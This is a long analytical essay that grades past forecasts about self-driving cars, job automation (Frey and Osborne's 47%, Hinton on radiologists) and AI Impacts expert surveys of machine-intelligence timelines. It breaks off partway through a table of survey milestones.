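| December 2015 | Complete autonomy on any road | December 2017 | Level 2 only | Almost 9 years, still open |
| October 2016 | Los Angeles to New York without a touch | End of 2017 | No such drive | At least 8½ years |
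| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | 2020 | None | Almost 6 years, still open |
| April 2019 | Cars built without manual controls | About April 2021 | None | 5 years |
| April 2020 | Robotaxis in some markets | 2021 | None | 4 years |
| July 2020 | Basic functions of Level 5 | End of 2020 | Level 2 only | Almost 6 years, still open |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | End of 2025 | Rides with monitors on board | 3 weeks in Texas, still open in California |
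| January 2025 | Unsupervised paid rides in Austin | June 2025 | Paid rides with a monitor | 7 months |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for half the US population | End of 2025 | Service in two areas, with staff on board | 11 months, still open |
| January 2026 | Cybercab production begins | April 2026 | Very slow production | None |

Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee found the million robotaxis so implausible that both said they would eat every one on the road at the end of 2020. None of them were on the road by then.

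The shorter delays towards the bottom of the table don't show that Musk was learning, because recent promises have had less time to run late. A promise due at the end of 2025 can't be more than a year late in December 2026. A better test is how far away he put full autonomy each time he was asked. In October 2014 he said nine years, and fourteen months later he said two. In May 2017 he thought a driver would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years, and in November 2018 he expected full self-driving "next year". In every year from 2019 to 2023, he expected it, or something close to it, within the same year.

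In the little over nine years between December 2015 and April 2025, Musk's promised date for full autonomy moved back by eight years, so the wait he predicted became shorter. Someone who had learned from the early misses would have predicted longer waits. His first date, 2023, was closer to the truth than any other he gave before that year. Jalopnik reviewed his promises year by year and found that they "don't improve or really change". Anyone who predicted each January that Tesla wouldn't launch a driverless service that year would have been right every time until 2026.

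His record did improve when he promised less, such as one city or one production line a few months ahead. The driverless Austin service was only seven months late, and Cybercab production began in the month he had named. His broader promises haven't improved. In January 2026 he expected fully autonomous vehicles in a quarter to half of the United States by the end of the year, including dozens of major cities, and Tesla has reached eight. That month he also expected regulators in Europe and China to approve Tesla's driver-assistance software in February. 刘 reports that he was still hoping for both approvals in December.

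Most of Musk's predictions are too early, and his record on self-driving is worse. Hudson Labs (2026), a financial research company, graded 151 of his public predictions about Tesla against their deadlines. Of the 47 he made between February 2019 and January 2022, 11 were about self-driving or robotaxis. Only one of those, the release of a limited test version of the software, came true on time. Of the 33 other predictions with a clear outcome, seven came true on time.

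The larger difference is in the length of the delays. Twelve of his late predictions on other subjects, including factory openings and vehicle launches, eventually came true, with a median delay of about five months. An investor could plan around a delay of that length. The self-driving promises from the same period are four to six years late, or still open.

### Forecasts of mass adoption

Consultants and academics mostly asked when driverless cars would account for a large share of traffic, and their answers differed widely. In 2017 the think tank RethinkX forecast that fleets of driverless electric cars would provide 95% of American passenger miles within ten years of regulators approving them, which it took to mean by 2030. The consultancy McKinsey wrote in 2016 that up to 15% of new cars sold in 2030 could be fully autonomous, a forecast that is almost impossible to refute because of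 the words "up to" and "could".

Todd Litman of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute in Canada was much more cautious. His *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*, which he has updated repeatedly since the mid-2010s, starts from how quickly earlier car technologies spread. Automatic transmissions and airbags took decades to go from expensive options to standard equipment, and cars stay on the road for a long time. Litman expected that in the 2020s driverless cars would cost much more than conventional ones and account for 1% to 4% of travel. He didn't expect them to make up around half of new sales until the 2040s.

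Even Litman seems to have been too optimistic about the 2020s. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so his lower figure of 1% would require 33 billion autonomous miles in a single year. Waymo had covered 200 million in its entire history by August 2026, or about 0.006% of a year's driving. RethinkX's forecast would require more than 90 times Litman's lower figure within four years.

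Like most forecasters at the time, Litman also thought mainly about privately owned cars, but nearly all driverless travel so far has been in taxis. He was right that adoption would be slow, and car buyers' past behaviour turned out to be a much better guide than the industry's enthusiasm.

### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel, and promised to review them every January until 2050. Few forecasters have made a similar commitment. He never changes the original wording of the predictions and adds comments alongside it.

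Most of Brooks's predictions take the form "NET 2028", meaning that something will happen no earlier than 2028. A few have a "BY" date, by which he expects it to have happened, but only one of the 18 entries in his table on cars does. The NET format favours a sceptic, because a prediction fails only if the event comes early and counts as correct even if the event never comes. Brooks also gives no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him. Still, his dates were informative in 2018, because so many executives were naming earlier ones.

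Brooks's best forecast was probably that robotaxis wouldn't operate in ten major US cities before 2025. Waymo operated in three cities at the end of 2024 and five at the end of 2025, and it passed ten during 2026. Many of the executives on his list had expected full autonomy by about 2020. Brooks got one detail wrong, assuming that the same cars would also be used with drivers at other times.

Brooks also predicted that robotaxis wouldn't reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In mid-2026 he declared this prediction correct 18 months early, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He expected Waymo to double to ten cities in 2026 and didn't believe it could then grow fivefold in a single year. Waymo has since nearly tripled to 14 cities, so it would need to grow by a factor of about three and a half to reach 50. That would still be a big jump, and the prediction looks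 safe.

His worst forecast was that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose any pickup and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. By January 2025 he was writing that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", so his date was at least eight years too late. General Motors had promised something similar for 2019, which was about five years too early.

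Brooks also seems to have underestimated Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that it was not on a path to becoming a real service and that a model without a steering wheel was years away from realistic deployment. Eight months later, Tesla added Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, to its Austin fleet. Brooks had also said that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox mattered in the United States. Tesla is still a distant second to Waymo, but its service is much larger than Zoox's.

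Others declared victory for the sceptics too soon. In January 2024 the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described them as "ultimately validated" after the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. That was true of Cruise, but Waymo kept operating, and less than three years later it was giving 1.5 million rides a month in California.

Brooks admits that some of his successes came easily. He predicted that freeways wouldn't have dedicated lanes for driverless cars before 2021, and that garages where cars park themselves wouldn't turn a profit before 2023. Both predictions were correct, but mainly because almost nobody tried to build these things. In 2022 he asked, "do I really deserve credit for predicting they wouldn't happen for a while?" He regards the predictions as too optimistic because he had expected the industry to take these easier routes.

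### Do strict definitions flatter his record?

Brooks doesn't count the 2032 prediction as simply wrong. In January 2025 he introduced a category called "hemming and hawing" for technology that looks like what he had said would take much longer but isn't what companies had promised. He argues that Waymo's cars aren't truly driverless because they can ask remote staff for help.

Readers objected at once in *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), an online discussion of that year's review. One commenter called Brooks's standard so broad and ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did would meet it. Even if Waymo showed that its cars needed help only once in a thousand miles, the commenter suggested, Brooks could still say that this wasn't self-driving. Another told him to put his predictions on a platform such as Metaculus, where he would have to agree resolution criteria in advance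 and let someone else apply them.

Brooks replies that he was answering the promises of 2017, which were about cars that drove themselves. In his mid-2026 update he lists three groups who support Waymo's cars: customer agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who tell a car in difficulty to turn left instead of right, and gig workers who go out to close doors that passengers have left open. He contrasts this with his own company's warehouse robots, which work without remote operators.

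An incident during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 supports him. Waymo's cars came to thousands of dark traffic lights. A human driver would have treated each one as a four-way stop, but many of the cars sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked intersections.

But the ordinary rate of assistance is much lower than Brooks supposed. In January 2026 he wrote that people believed remote staff stepped in every few miles. The California data that Hubbard analysed for the third quarter of 2026 show 161,824 stops for remote assistance, which is about four per hundred rides, or one every 200 miles or so. The figure counts only stops, so it may exclude help given to moving cars, but "every few miles" would be right only if almost all of the help were excluded.

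Brooks ruled out remote operation before Waymo succeeded in San Francisco. He didn't mention remote help in his 2018 prediction, but a year later, in a comment on a neighbouring prediction, he wrote that driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle, "or even operating it remotely". However, Waymo's staff give the car advice while its software does the driving, and it takes a generous reading to call that operating it remotely.

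The objection is fair for Brooks's 2032 prediction, which should count as wrong, but it doesn't much weaken the rest of his record on robotaxis. For his prediction about 50 cities, he relaxed his definition to count services like Waymo's, and he still expects to be right. His prediction about ten cities holds under either definition.

### What forecasters expected

Expert panels started forecasting much later than the executives, when there was already a working service to measure. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, asked what share of US ride-hailing trips Level 4 cars would provide. The share was 0.27% in late 2024. The median expert forecast for 2027 was 7.3%, while one superforecaster said 2.2%.

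The question is still open, but ride counts give a rough measure of progress. Waymo was giving about 150,000 rides a week in late 2024. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates that put a little under 60% of Waymo's cars in California. If its cars elsewhere are equally busy, California's 357,000 weekly rides imply about 630,000 nationwide. The article's title suggests up to 4 million rides a month, or about 920,000 a week.

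Scaling up from late 2024 puts the driverless share of ride-hailing trips at 1.1% to 1.7%, or somewhat less if people are taking more ride-hailing trips overall. Tesla adds a little. To reach 7.3%, driverless rides would have to grow another four- to sevenfold by the end of 2027. They grew by about that much between late 2024 and September 2026, but that took nearly two years, and growth in California has since slowed. To reach 2.2%, they would have to grow by 30% to 100%.

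The superforecaster's number currently looks closer, but it could easily turn out too low, and one person's answer is weak evidence about superforecasters as a group. Both forecasts were far more realistic than Lyft's in 2016, which amounted to self-driving cars providing more than 50% of the company's rides by 2021. The panel had the advantage of starting from a measured share, while Lyft's president was describing a business that didn't exist yet.

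### "Some cities" and "anywhere"

Much of the disagreement about who was right comes from judging the same forecasts by two definitions of when self-driving cars arrive. By the loose definition, they arrived when members of the public could ride across part of a city with nobody at the wheel, while by the strict one, they arrive when a car can go anywhere without human help.

| Forecast | Loose reading | Strict reading |
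|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012: ordinary people can use self-driving cars by 2017 | 3 years late | Still hasn't happened |
| Musk, 2015: complete autonomy by December 2017 | 8 years late, for Tesla | Still hasn't happened |
| Musk, 2019: a million robotaxis in 2020 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Brooks, 2018: no free-roaming city robotaxi service before 2032 | Wrong by 8 years | Correct so far |
| Brooks, 2018: robotaxis in fewer than 50 big cities before 2028 | Almost certainly correct | Correct so far |
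| Los Angeles Times column, 2024: sceptics validated | Overtaken within months | Still defensible |

Running a driverless service in one city is much easier than building a car that can drive itself anywhere, because the company can map the city's streets, leave out the difficult ones, suspend service in bad weather and keep staff nearby to rescue stuck cars. Brooks noted in January 2026 that Waymo hadn't said when it would operate in cities with heavy snow. Waymo has since opened in Denver, where this winter will test how well its cars handle snow.

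Musk pointed out in 2017 that you wouldn't be comfortable falling asleep in a car that crashes once in a thousand times. Each further reduction in the crash rate requires handling rarer situations, few of which will come up in a demonstration drive. This is one reason an impressive demonstration is such weak evidence of when the product will be finished.

It is fairest to judge each forecast by its own wording. Google promised that ordinary people would be able to use the cars, and Waymo fulfilled that promise three years late. Musk promised cars that could drive themselves on any road in any condition, and a taxi service in eight cities doesn't fulfil that. Brooks's 2032 prediction allowed for a restricted area, so the service in San Francisco is enough to prove him wrong.

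## How have predictions of job automation fared?

The best-known number about automation and work is 47%, which is the share of US employment that Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, estimated to be at high risk of computerisation. Many readers took this to mean that almost half of all jobs would soon disappear. But unlike the promises about self-driving cars, which named a product and a date, the estimate had no clear date, and Frey and Osborne deny that it was a prediction.

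### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) used a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation and rates the abilities they require. The database provided usable data on 702 occupations, covering 97% of American jobs.

At a workshop in Oxford, they and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 of these occupations by hand, choosing the ones they felt surest about. They asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do each job's tasks, given enough data. An occupation got a 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks and a 0 otherwise. They gave 37 ones and 33 zeros.

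They then needed a way to extend these labels to the other 632 occupations. Frey and Osborne picked nine ratings from the database to represent three "bottlenecks", meaning abilities that they expected machines to lack for some time:

- **Perception and manipulation:** finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces.
- **Creative intelligence:** originality and knowledge of fine arts.
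- **Social intelligence:** social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others.

A classifier, a program that learns to sort things from labelled examples, fitted a pattern linking the nine ratings to the 70 labels. It gave every occupation a score f, which the formula 1/(1 + e^−f) turned into a probability. For example, a score of 0 becomes 50% and a score of 3 becomes 95%.

To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labels and had it predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled safe, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were right, because nobody had yet automated most of these jobs.

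The last step was to add up employment in every occupation with at least a 70% probability of automation, which came to 47% of total employment. The 70% cut-off is arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) repeated the calculation with slightly different employment data and found 64% of workers at high risk with a cut-off of 50%, and 31% with a cut-off of 90%.

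Coelli and Borland also doubt the labels. Workshop participants labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although these jobs involve interviewing staff and advising clients on what the accounts mean. The participants also assumed that the data were available, which made many skilled jobs look easier to automate than they are, because collecting information is a large part of the work.

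Osborne and Frey (2018) defended the classifier in *Automation and the future of work* with the example of waiters. The experts had labelled waiters safe from automation, but the classifier rated them at risk, and Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, later opened. Eatsa closed its restaurants in 2019.

### Was it a forecast?

Both sides of this argument can quote the original paper. Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they listed wages, regulation and public resistance among the factors they left out. They also wrote that the jobs at risk "could be automated relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two", and they expected computers to replace most transport, logistics and office support workers in a first wave.

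Five years later, they said, "Our study wasn't even a prediction," and compared their figure to the state of farming in 1900, when over 40% of American workers were in agriculture. Less than 2% are now, but nobody in 1900 could have said how quickly the change would come.

By then the 47% figure had spread widely. According to the New Statesman, Barack Obama's economic advisers adopted the method, as did the Bank of England, which put the British figure at 35%. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, treated the 47% as a failed prediction of job losses and blamed flawed methods, among other things.

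Frey and Osborne's 47% figure was a claim about what machines would be capable of, so it isn't fair to score it as a forecast of job losses. Its time frame, "a decade or two" from 2013, could also mean anything from 2023 to 2033. But Frey and Osborne are still accountable for some predictions in the paper. If their probabilities contain useful information about automation, jobs with high probabilities should tend to do worse than jobs with low ones. The bottlenecks they identified were also forecasts of what machines would be unable to do over the same period.

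Frey and Osborne's prediction that creativity would limit automation has held up badly. They thought that a computer would need a human-like store of knowledge to make a subtle joke, and that highly creative occupations were unlikely to be automated in the coming decades. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which people found jokes by an early version of ChatGPT at least as funny as jokes by humans.

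Frey and Osborne's classifier gave writers' jobs a 4% chance of being automatable and editors' jobs 6%. Both are now among the occupations whose tasks overlap most with what people ask Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, to do. Frey and Osborne expected driving to be automated early, but that has been much slower.

None of this proves the 4% estimate wrong, because helping writers isn't the same as replacing them. But Frey and Osborne seem to have got the order of events partly backwards. Fortune (2023) reported that they had revisited their paper to ask whether they had underestimated automation's near-term effects.

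### From 47% to 9%

In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk. They argued that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people with the same job title do different tasks. For example, Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of being automatable, but only 24% of those clerks do their jobs without any group work or face-to-face contact.

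Arntz and her colleagues reused Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation, although people often describe their work as a separate assessment of tasks. They took an international survey in which workers report what they do, and gave each American worker the probabilities for occupations in that worker's broad group. They then estimated how the probability varied with workers' tasks and other characteristics, and used the result to predict a new probability for each worker. Few of these predictions exceeded 70%.

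Osborne and Frey objected that the "other characteristics" included sex, education and income. By that logic, a taxi driver with a doctorate would be less likely to lose work to a self-driving car than one without. They also doubted that the work of cashiers or truck drivers varies enough from person to person to explain such a large gap.

Coelli and Borland, who are critics of the 47% estimate, also doubt the explanation. The survey sorts workers into only 39 broad groups, which blurs the differences between occupations. Suppose two equally large occupations have automation probabilities of 95% and 35%. If a survey merges them and assigns every worker the average of 65%, the share of workers above the 70% threshold falls from half to zero, though nobody's job has changed.

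The two estimates rest on the same 70 labels, so they reflect the same view of what machines can do and differ mostly in how they spread those labels across workers. A later estimate by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, put 14% of jobs at high risk on average and 10% in the United States, as Hyee recounts. But Osborne and Frey point out that the median job in that study had a 48% chance of being automatable.

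### What happened to the jobs at risk

Several researchers have since compared these risk scores with employment figures.

| Check | Jobs compared | Period | Change in higher-risk jobs | Change in lower-risk jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coelli and Borland | 701 US occupations | 2013–2018 | +7% | +11% |
| OECD | 38 occupation groups in 21 countries | 2012–2019 | +6% | +18% |
| Broady and colleagues | 70 US occupations | 2019–2024 | −3% | +8% |

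In all three, the riskier jobs did worse, so the scores had some predictive value, but not much. The gap Coelli and Borland found between high-risk occupations and the rest could easily be due to chance (p = 0.148). The exact probabilities predicted growth better, but they still explained only about 2% of its variation. An occupation rated at 100% grew by about 6.6 percentage points less than one rated at 0%.

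Coelli and Borland also compared the scores with an older, simpler rule, which did at least as well. Since 2003, economists have sorted jobs by whether they are routine or non-routine, and manual or cognitive. Routine cognitive jobs, mostly in offices and sales, grew by about 1% over the five years, while the other three groups grew by 11% to 12%. Once Coelli and Borland accounted for these categories, Frey and Osborne's probabilities did almost nothing more to explain job growth.

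Some predictions for individual occupations were far off. Personal care aides were predicted to be at high risk, but their number nearly doubled, from 1.14 million to over 2 million. ITIF, which followed employment up to 2021, found that the number of insurance underwriters grew by 16.4% despite their having the highest predicted risk, while the number of recreational therapists, who had the lowest, fell by 8.9%. The correlation between predicted risk and job loss was 0.26, so predicted risk accounted for about 7% of the variation in job loss.

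Georgieff and Milanez report the most favourable result in the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021). They tested the OECD's own 14% estimate, not Frey and Osborne's, and found the gap between 6% and 18% growth shown in the table. Total employment still rose in every country, and it rose no more slowly in countries with more jobs at risk. The model's riskiest group, food preparation assistants, was the second-fastest growing. The OECD suggests that automation may create jobs by making goods cheaper, and it attributes some of the growth to the recovery from the financial crisis.

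Broady and colleagues found that employment fell by an average of 6% in moderate-risk jobs and 3% in high-risk ones. The difference depends on one small high-risk occupation, fashion models, whose employment rose by 131%. Every occupation in the group has equal weight in the average, and without models the high-risk figure would also be about −6%. The researchers drew the 70 occupations from lists of the jobs most and least suited to AI, so the sample isn't random.

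A job on the list may disappear for reasons unrelated to AI. The number of telemarketers fell by 51% between 2008 and 2018, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) attributes mostly to caller ID and "do not call" registries. The bureau reviewed occupations that writers on automation had singled out as vulnerable and found no general acceleration in job losses compared with the years before modern AI.

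The review also shows how hard it is for anyone to forecast employment. The bureau's economists expected the number of computer programmers to fall by 3% over the same decade, but it fell by 41%. They expected 17% more surgeons, but there were 30% fewer. They expected the number of translators to grow by 22%, and it grew by 49%, even though machine translation was improving quickly.

### Hinton and the radiologists

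Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, made a much more definite forecast. At a conference in 2016 he said, "People should stop training radiologists now," because he thought it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. According to The New Republic, he also said, "It might be 10 years," though that part of the quotation is less famous. His deadline was therefore 2021, or 2026 at the latest.

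The economist Joshua Gans, who was at the conference, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training people. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on how hospitals, insurers and regulators work.

The advice was clearly wrong. The United States has about 10% more radiologists than it did ten years ago, according to an economist quoted in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That is a little slower than the 15% per decade that BLS reports for 2000 to 2019, but not for lack of work, since 7,469 positions were open in May 2026, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days. Average pay rose 9% in 2025, to $571,000.

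The number of training places didn't fall either, and American programmes offered a record 1,208 in 2025. But the trainee doctor who wrote the New Republic article knows a few people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's. Training takes five or six years, so they would have qualified during a shortage.

The prediction about diagnosis has done better, though for reading images it seems to have taken about ten years rather than five. In 2024 the same trainee wrote that deep learning still couldn't do what a radiologist does. According to a 2025 analysis quoted by Gans, most products looked for one condition in one type of image, so a hospital would need dozens to cover a day's work. But by 2026 Knowable Magazine credited Hinton with foresight, because radiologists now work alongside software that matches or exceeds their performance.

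Radiologists kept their jobs partly because diagnosis takes up only about a third of their time. They also supervise scans, talk to other doctors and sometimes carry out procedures. Demand also rose, partly because AI made scans faster and cheaper, and caseloads grew 25% between 2018 and early 2025. And Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

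Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis. According to The Decoder, he now thinks he was wrong about the speed but right about the direction, and that AI is making radiologists more efficient and accurate. This is a reasonable defence of his prediction, but it doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists, because a tool that helps them is not a reason to train no more of them.

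Gans finds the survival of radiologists' jobs encouraging for other workers, because radiology looked like one of the most exposed professions. I would put less weight on it than he does if payment rules protect radiologists as much as they seem to. Proofreaders have no such protection, and their number fell by a third between 2019 and 2024, according to Broady and colleagues.

### Forecasts about language models

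Language models renewed the debate, and researchers again started by measuring exposure. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. They estimated that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and that about 19% had at least half. They avoided the problems with Frey and Osborne's study by rating tasks directly and saying that they weren't predicting when the technology would be adopted.

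In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu forecast a small productivity gain from AI. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks in the US economy, and that companies would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He put the average cost saving on the automated tasks at a little over 14%. Multiplying that saving by the 4.6% share gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade.

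Executives expected far more disruption. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. Soon afterwards Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that AI would replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States, without saying when.

| Forecast | Due | Status in December 2026 |
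|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne: 47% of jobs automatable | 2023 to 2033 | Open |
| Hinton: AI better than radiologists | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Late, but roughly right for reading images |
| Eloundou and colleagues: task exposure | No date | Not a forecast |
| Acemoglu: productivity gain of about 0.7% | 2034 | Open |
| Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs | 2030 at the latest | Open |
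| Farley: half of white-collar workers | No date | Impossible to score |

Acemoglu's forecast could fail well before 2034. If AI added half a percentage point a year to productivity, the gain would exceed his ten-year total in less than two years. He based his estimate of cost savings on experiments with early chat assistants, and AI now does much more of the work in some fields. Spotify, for example, has announced that most of its developers no longer need to write their own code. But national productivity growth often changes by a percentage point or more from one year to the next, so AI's contribution is hard to isolate.

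Employment figures up to 2024 gave little support to pessimistic predictions. Broady and colleagues found that employment in the occupations best suited to AI rose by 4% between 2019 and 2024, while it fell by about 1% in those least suited to it. But there were some early signs of trouble. Employment in the best-suited occupations peaked in 2023 and fell slightly the next year. The number of interpreters and translators fell by 9% over the five years, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected 20% growth by 2029.

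US employers announced 300,749 job cuts between January and April 2026, including 83,387 in April, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Broady and colleagues, who cite these figures, caution that not all recent cuts can be attributed directly to AI, though many came alongside announcements of restructuring or more spending on AI.

These counts are a poor measure of AI's effect on employment. They leave out the jobs that other employers created in the same months. They also leave out people whom companies never hired, and a loss of entry-level work might well show up there first.

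Companies' own explanations for layoffs are inconclusive. Snap and Block have cited AI when laying off staff, but a company that hired too many people may prefer blaming AI to admitting the mistake. Spending on AI can also lead to layoffs without AI doing any of the work. Oracle began layoffs in March 2026 that could affect 20,000 to 30,000 employees, while spending more on AI data centres. Challenger suggests that technology companies may be shifting money from jobs to AI even where AI isn't replacing workers.

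Amodei's forecast has more than three years to run. Even if AI had caused every job cut announced in the first four months of 2026, the total would equal only about 3.5% of 2024 employment in the 38 occupations that Broady and colleagues counted as best suited to AI. Job losses would have to speed up greatly for him to be right. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Amodei has more recently argued that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work. His 2025 forecast should be the one scored in 2030, although people will be able to dispute whether he was wrong because he used the word "could".

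## How good have surveys of AI experts been?

Executives and economists choose which predictions about AI to make, and they often leave out the date or the probability. People who survey AI researchers avoid this by asking everyone the same questions and insisting on numbers. AI Impacts ran its first such survey in 2016, and the forecast dates for more than half of the tasks on its original list have now passed.

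### Who AI Impacts asks

The first survey went to every researcher who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 people contacted replied. In 2022 AI Impacts invited a random half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences. In 2023 it invited those who had published at six venues and offered each $50 for about 15 minutes' work.

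The organisers have kept most of the wording the same so that the answers can be compared over time. The two broadest questions are nearly the same. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that machines could do the same for every occupation. Both concern what is feasible, not what companies adopt.

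| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. At the end of October 2025, its leader still described the results as "coming soon" (Grace 2025, *FAQ*).

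### How the answers become one date

The 2047 date is the year when the experts' average probability reaches 50%. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 8 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The organisers fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to those three points to get that person's probability for every future year, then average everyone's probabilities year by year. News reports often call 2047 the median expert's forecast, although it isn't the middle answer from a list of years.

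The choice between mean and median matters when respondents disagree strongly. Suppose two researchers out of five put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90% and the other three put it at 5%. The mean is 39%, but the median is 5%. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found this kind of split for full automation. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near one.

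Adamczewski merged the two questions and used the median probability instead of the mean. His combined forecast reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. He has little confidence that the median is the better choice, but his result shows that reasonable analyses of the same answers can put the 50% date as far apart as 2047 and 2073.

The choice of curve matters less. A gamma curve can't always pass through all three of a respondent's points, and in one case the fitted curve gave 99.98% where the respondent had said 90%. But Adamczewski found that more flexible curves barely changed the overall result.

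### Two wordings, decades apart

AI Impacts asks half of its respondents how many years it will take until a milestone has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. It asks the other half how likely the milestone is to be feasible within a given number of years, such as 10, 20 or 40. Someone with a settled opinion should give equivalent answers to both questions. But in 2023 the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 17 years, while the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

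The gap also appears in the raw answers. The median respondent gave 20 years when asked how long it would take for HLMI to become 50% likely, but gave only a 30% chance when asked how likely HLMI was within 20 years. With the second wording, the median answer reached 50% only at 40 years. Nobody knows which wording produces better forecasts, so the organisers combine the two.

The gap between HLMI and full automation is larger and harder to justify. Respondents in all three surveys put full automation 69 to 104 years after HLMI. But if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, since jobs consist of tasks. Full automation should then come no later than HLMI, or only slightly later.

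*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers some possible reasons. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question on full automation, respondents also consider four specific occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's work may make automation seem further away than thinking about "every task" does.

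In answer to a third, indirect question, respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they joined it. Extending those rates in a straight line gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because one area reaching human level is much less than machines doing everything.

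Adamczewski found that the HLMI date gets far more publicity than the full automation date. Quoting only the HLMI date, 2047, gives readers the more dramatic of the two answers.

### Thirteen years in fourteen months

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, it moved thirteen years closer, and the date for full automation moved 48 years closer. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between those two surveys.

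The change wasn't due to inviting more people, since respondents from the two original conferences gave almost the same HLMI date in 2023 as those from the four new venues. The change was also too large to be chance, at least among people who were asked to name years (p = 0.0001).

Some of the movement was surely sensible, since AI had improved a lot. But the forecasts for individual tasks hardly changed. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. The comparison with 2016 is odder still, because the forecast for HLMI had moved 14 years closer by 2023, while the forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks that the organisers compared had moved further away. These changes can be consistent, since the HLMI date depends on the last task that machines master, but they suggest that many respondents don't work out their HLMI date from what they expect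 of particular tasks.

Smaller surveys have moved by as much in the opposite direction. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents in 2019. The group's combined forecast for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

So a reader in 2022 should have treated "2060" as a rough guess that could move by a decade or more within a year or two. The 2023 survey's date deserves the same caution, because changing the form of the question moves it by 17 years, more than the date moved between the two surveys. Later progress does at least support the direction of that move.

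### How the 2016 milestones turned out

Many of the surveys' forecasts about narrower tasks can already be graded, unlike their forecasts of HLMI. In 2016 respondents gave dates for 32 tasks and expected 20 of them to be feasible within ten years, by mid-2026. The table covers 16 of those 20, plus two mathematical tasks that became feasible long before their forecast dates. The other four, such as recognising an object after seeing one picture of it, are too hard to date.

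The forecast is the year by which experts gave a 50% chance of arrival. The year of arrival is the approximate year of the first well-known system that seems to meet the description. "On time" means within two years of the forecast.

| Task | Forecast | Arrived | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new Angry Birds levels | 2019 | Not by then | Late |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | On time |
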